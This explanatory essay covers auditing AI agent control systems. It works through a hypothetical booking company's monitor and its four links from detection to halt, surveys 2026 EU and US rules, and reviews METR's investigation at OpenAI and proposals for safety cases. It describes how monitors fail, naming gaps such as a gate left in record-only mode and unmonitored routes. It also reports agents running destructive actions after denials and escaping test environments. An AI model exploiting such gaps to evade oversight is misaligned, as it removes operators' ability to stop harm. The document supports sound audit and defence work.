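A hypothetical company runs a hotel-booking website. Its coding agent can merge code, change the live database and edit cloud settings. The company claims that from 1 January to 30 June its monitoring system reliably stopped the agent's destructive actions in production (the live systems that customers use), except those an authorised person had approved.

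The auditor divides this claim into the four links and agrees with the company on what would count as a failure before either sees the results. Otherwise, both would be tempted to excuse whatever went wrong.

| Link | Question | Evidence | Test | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | Does every destructive change pass through the monitor before it runs? | Database and cloud logs, matched to the monitor's log | A decoy change on each route | A destructive change with no earlier verdict |
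| Flagged | Does the monitor flag the actions that the company lists as destructive? | Test results for each version in use during the period | 50 planted commands in ordinary-looking sessions | More than 10% missed |
| Decision to stop | Does every flag lead to a refusal, or to a release by someone with authority? | Settings history, final record of each flag, permissions of on-call staff | An unannounced severe flag at 3 a.m. | A flagged action that ran without a release |
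| In time | Does the stop take effect before the harm? | The target's own records, times when credentials were revoked | A decoy deletion and the halt of a disposable run | A changed decoy, or anything from the run still active after two minutes |

For the first link, the database and cloud logs record 300 destructive changes by the agent. The monitor logged a verdict before each one, and it also received the decoys on all five routes. For the second link, it flagged 46 of the 50 planted commands. That is within the agreed limit, but with so few commands tested, the true miss rate could be as high as about 19%.

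The fourth link passes too. The decoy table survives, and the last helper program from the disposable run stops after 40 seconds. On the third link, the engineer on call answers the 3 a.m. flag and pauses the run within eleven minutes.

The auditor then reconciles the flags with their outcomes and finds 14 destructive actions that ran after a denial, with no release on record. All 14 ran during the same 23 days in March. According to the settings history, a harness upgrade had put the gate into record-only mode, where it stayed until an engineer happened to notice. The developers wanted most of these actions, and none did lasting damage.

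### How one failed link changes the opinion

A Type 1 auditor who came on 30 June would have correctly given a clean opinion for that date, but a Type 2 auditor can't give one for the six months.

Good results on three links can't make up for a zero on the other, because the four values are multiplied together. The company might still ask for a mark of "mostly effective", since three links passed and the third link, which failed, worked on 158 of 181 days. Suppose that on ordinary days the four values are 1.00, 0.92, 0.95 and 0.98. The system then stops about 86% of harmful actions on those days, and none during the 23 days in March when the third link was not working. If harmful actions were equally likely on every day, the average would be about 75%. That average is a poor summary, because the monitoring system would not have stopped an agent that started deleting bookings on 10 March.

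Auditors have standard types of opinion for such cases. In a qualified opinion, the auditor accepts the claim with a stated exception, here the 23 days. That is probably right for this company, since the fault was serious but confined to known dates. If the gate had been in record-only mode for the whole six months, the auditor would reject the claim in an adverse opinion. If the settings history and the March logs were missing, the auditor would have too little evidence for any conclusion and would have to disclaim an opinion.

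Failures on other links could have different effects. If the monitor missed 30% of the planted commands, the share of harmful actions stopped would drop to about 65% rather than zero. If scheduled scripts bypassed the monitor, the auditor might still give an opinion on the other routes and exclude the scripts by name.

Another control could also have covered the gap. If the agent's account had lacked permission to delete anything in production during March, the customers' bookings would have been safe. The opinion should then credit the permissions, so that nobody later widens them believing that the monitor protected the bookings.

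Repairing the gate doesn't change the audit opinion for March. For the next period, the auditor would want to see a proof test after every harness upgrade.

### What the law requires

No law described here would require the booking company to commission this audit. As of early October 2026, the rules that come closest apply to particular uses of AI, to the largest developers, or to auditors.

The EU AI Act is the only one of them that requires a means of stopping the system. This requirement applies to high-risk systems, such as those that companies use to screen job applicants or banks use to judge creditworthiness. These systems must be able to record events automatically, and the companies that supply and use them must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The people who oversee a system must be able, where appropriate and proportionate, to bring it to a halt in a safe state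 with a stop button or a similar procedure.

The Act doesn't prescribe a periodic test of the stop button. Suppliers must test a high-risk system against the Act's requirements, which include the stop, before they sell it or put it into service. A button that passes this test could still develop a fault a year later. According to The National Law Review, an EU amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery.

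In the United States, Illinois has gone furthest in requiring audits. SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. Large frontier developers are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that similar laws in California and New York have no such requirement. The maximum penalty in Illinois is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is small for companies of this size.

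The Illinois auditor checks compliance with the law's requirements for a safety framework, a published document in which the developer explains how it manages catastrophic risks. The framework must cover how the developer responds to critical safety incidents and how it manages the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight. These provisions don't mention a stop function or a test of one. But the developer must follow its own framework, so if it promises a monthly halt test there, the auditor has to check whether the tests took place. If the developer promises nothing specific, the auditor has much less to check. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, so a determined auditor could ask for proof tests.

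Governor Newsom signed two California laws on auditors in September 2026. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office presents one of them, SB 813, as a first-in-the-nation framework for independent assessments (*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). The law gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for designating expert assessors, but it explicitly doesn't require any company to hire one (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Applicants propose their own assessment methods, which could include end-to-end tests of a halt, and the agency could favour those who include such tests.

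The second law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must set up a registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or conduct the audits the law covers without registering. Auditors may not seek a job with a company while auditing it or have interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Neither California law requires a stop function or a test of one.

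The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* names the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, and reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

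The accord has four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. According to the passages quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the outside auditor assesses whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". An accountant would take this to cover how the controls operate as well as how they are designed, which is more demanding than a review of design alone. But the accord doesn't specify what period the assessment must cover, and it doesn't list stopping an agent among the things to assess. A company could show an auditor a monitor that flags everything it should and claim that its detection operates as intended, even if nobody acts on the flags. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is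 no common auditor or single test method, though the companies have agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

| Instrument | Who it applies to | From when | Stop function | Test of the stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Suppliers and users of these systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Required | Before sale or first use, under a general testing duty |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Audits from 1 January 2028 | Not required | Not required |
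| California SB 813 | A state agency, and assessors who apply | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Not required | Not required |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | 1 January 2029 | Not required | Not required |
| White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily | Signed 29 September 2026 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned, though auditors assess "controls" in general |

The EU's algorithmic trading rules, which require a kill function, are more specific than any of the American texts. The companies that signed the accord could fix this themselves when they meet to set standards, by requiring the outside auditor to trigger a severe flag and check whether the run stops. Alamdari and colleagues cite earlier research that warns of superficial compliance when a law mandates audits without clear standards, and this could easily happen with the Illinois audits.

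### Who can do the audit

Few people are qualified to do these audits. Latham & Watkins expects the Illinois rules to severely limit the choice of auditors at first, because financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, and safety researchers may lack audit experience or enough independence. Checking whether a monitoring flag leads to a stop is probably the easiest part to staff, since security auditors already have most of the skills it requires.

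The audit also needs different access from an investigation of an agent's behaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. An auditor of the four links doesn't need the training data, and often doesn't need the model, because a script can send the test action. But the auditor does need the live settings and their history, the logs of the target systems, the alert and on-call records, and permission to trigger a real block and a real halt. Companies may find that permission harder to grant than access to transcripts.

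METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the best-documented example of the access an AI company has given outsiders after an incident. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They read about 1,300 transcripts with AI help and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

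The investigation wasn't an audit of OpenAI's controls. Its agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and OpenAI's planned repairs. The investigation also ended on 13 July, six days before the alert that led to the halt. So although METR had capable people on site, it could not have established whether the 27 June decision was reasonable or why the 19 July response took more than five hours.

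METR describes other limits that would matter in an audit. Its staff could not query the main model involved or take data directly from OpenAI's infrastructure, so they had to ask for each dataset. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI provided a much broader set for the third visit. The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so METR had to reconstruct them. An auditor needs those times to determine whether a halt came before the harm.

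One of METR's checks resembles the log comparison used to calculate a coverage figure. To find out how complete the transcripts were, its staff randomly sampled 100 messages that agents had posted and looked for the action behind each one. They concluded that the transcripts contained slightly over 90% of the relevant activity.

### Independence, confidentiality and cost

METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000, to analyse the transcripts. METR's work also depends on good relations with AI companies, and its staff worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. METR says this influenced some judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. The Illinois ban on financial interests wouldn't address this dependence on companies' goodwill. A legal right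 of access would help, because auditors would have less reason to please a company that couldn't turn them away.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except the scope and terms of the work. METR was allowed to indicate whether the removals mattered, and it reported that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where noted. Illinois gives the auditor access to unredacted material but lets the developer forbid copies and notes. The developer may also redact the published report if it describes and justifies the redactions.

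Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published list of unmonitored routes would help anyone who wanted to misuse them. But the result for each link, the dates of any failure and the number of tests reveal little dangerous information. A company could publish these along with the reporting figures that GovAI recommends, and let the auditor keep the details. A rule against copying or taking notes is harder to justify, because an auditor needs to keep evidence to defend the opinion later.

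Embedded evaluators, who work inside the company for months, would avoid some of these limits. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Anthropic committed to having such evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment. An evaluator who is there all year can watch an alert move through the queue and see whether a halted run quietly restarts, while a visiting evaluator has to rely on records and on drills during the visit.

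An evaluator who shares an office with company staff for a year becomes their colleague and may come to accept the company's reasons for postponing a test. Rotating evaluators and having them report directly to the board committee would help. The company also shouldn't be able to end an evaluator's access because of a finding.

An audit of the four links should need much less computing than METR's investigation did. Many of METR's transcripts ran to millions of tokens (word fragments), and a person or a program had to interpret them. A short program can do most of the matching between flags and outcomes. The larger burdens are the staff time for interviews and drills, and the interruption when an auditor stops something. A small team could probably audit the booking company in a few weeks.

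### Safety cases before training continues

An annual audit may come too late to prevent damage. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed writing safety cases before training continues. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants, railways and offshore platforms. Like OpenAI's 30-minute rule for alerts, a safety case reverses the burden of proof.

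The case for a training run might include the claim that the run ends within ten minutes if an agent leaves its test environment. The four links divide this into smaller claims, and each needs evidence from as far down the ranking as possible. A configuration export would be weak evidence that the halt ends every process, while a timed halt of a disposable run on the same cluster would be much stronger. The case also needs an expiry condition, because a new harness or model can invalidate the tests behind it.

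Such a requirement might have helped before OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July 2026, because someone would have had to argue in writing that the agents could no longer get out. But a reviewer could still have accepted the list of repairs and approved the restart.

The main weakness of safety cases is that the people writing them already want to go ahead and tend to collect evidence in favour. The reviewer therefore has to look for what is missing and needs the power to refuse approval. If the manager whose training run is waiting also approves the case, it will delay the run but not stop it.
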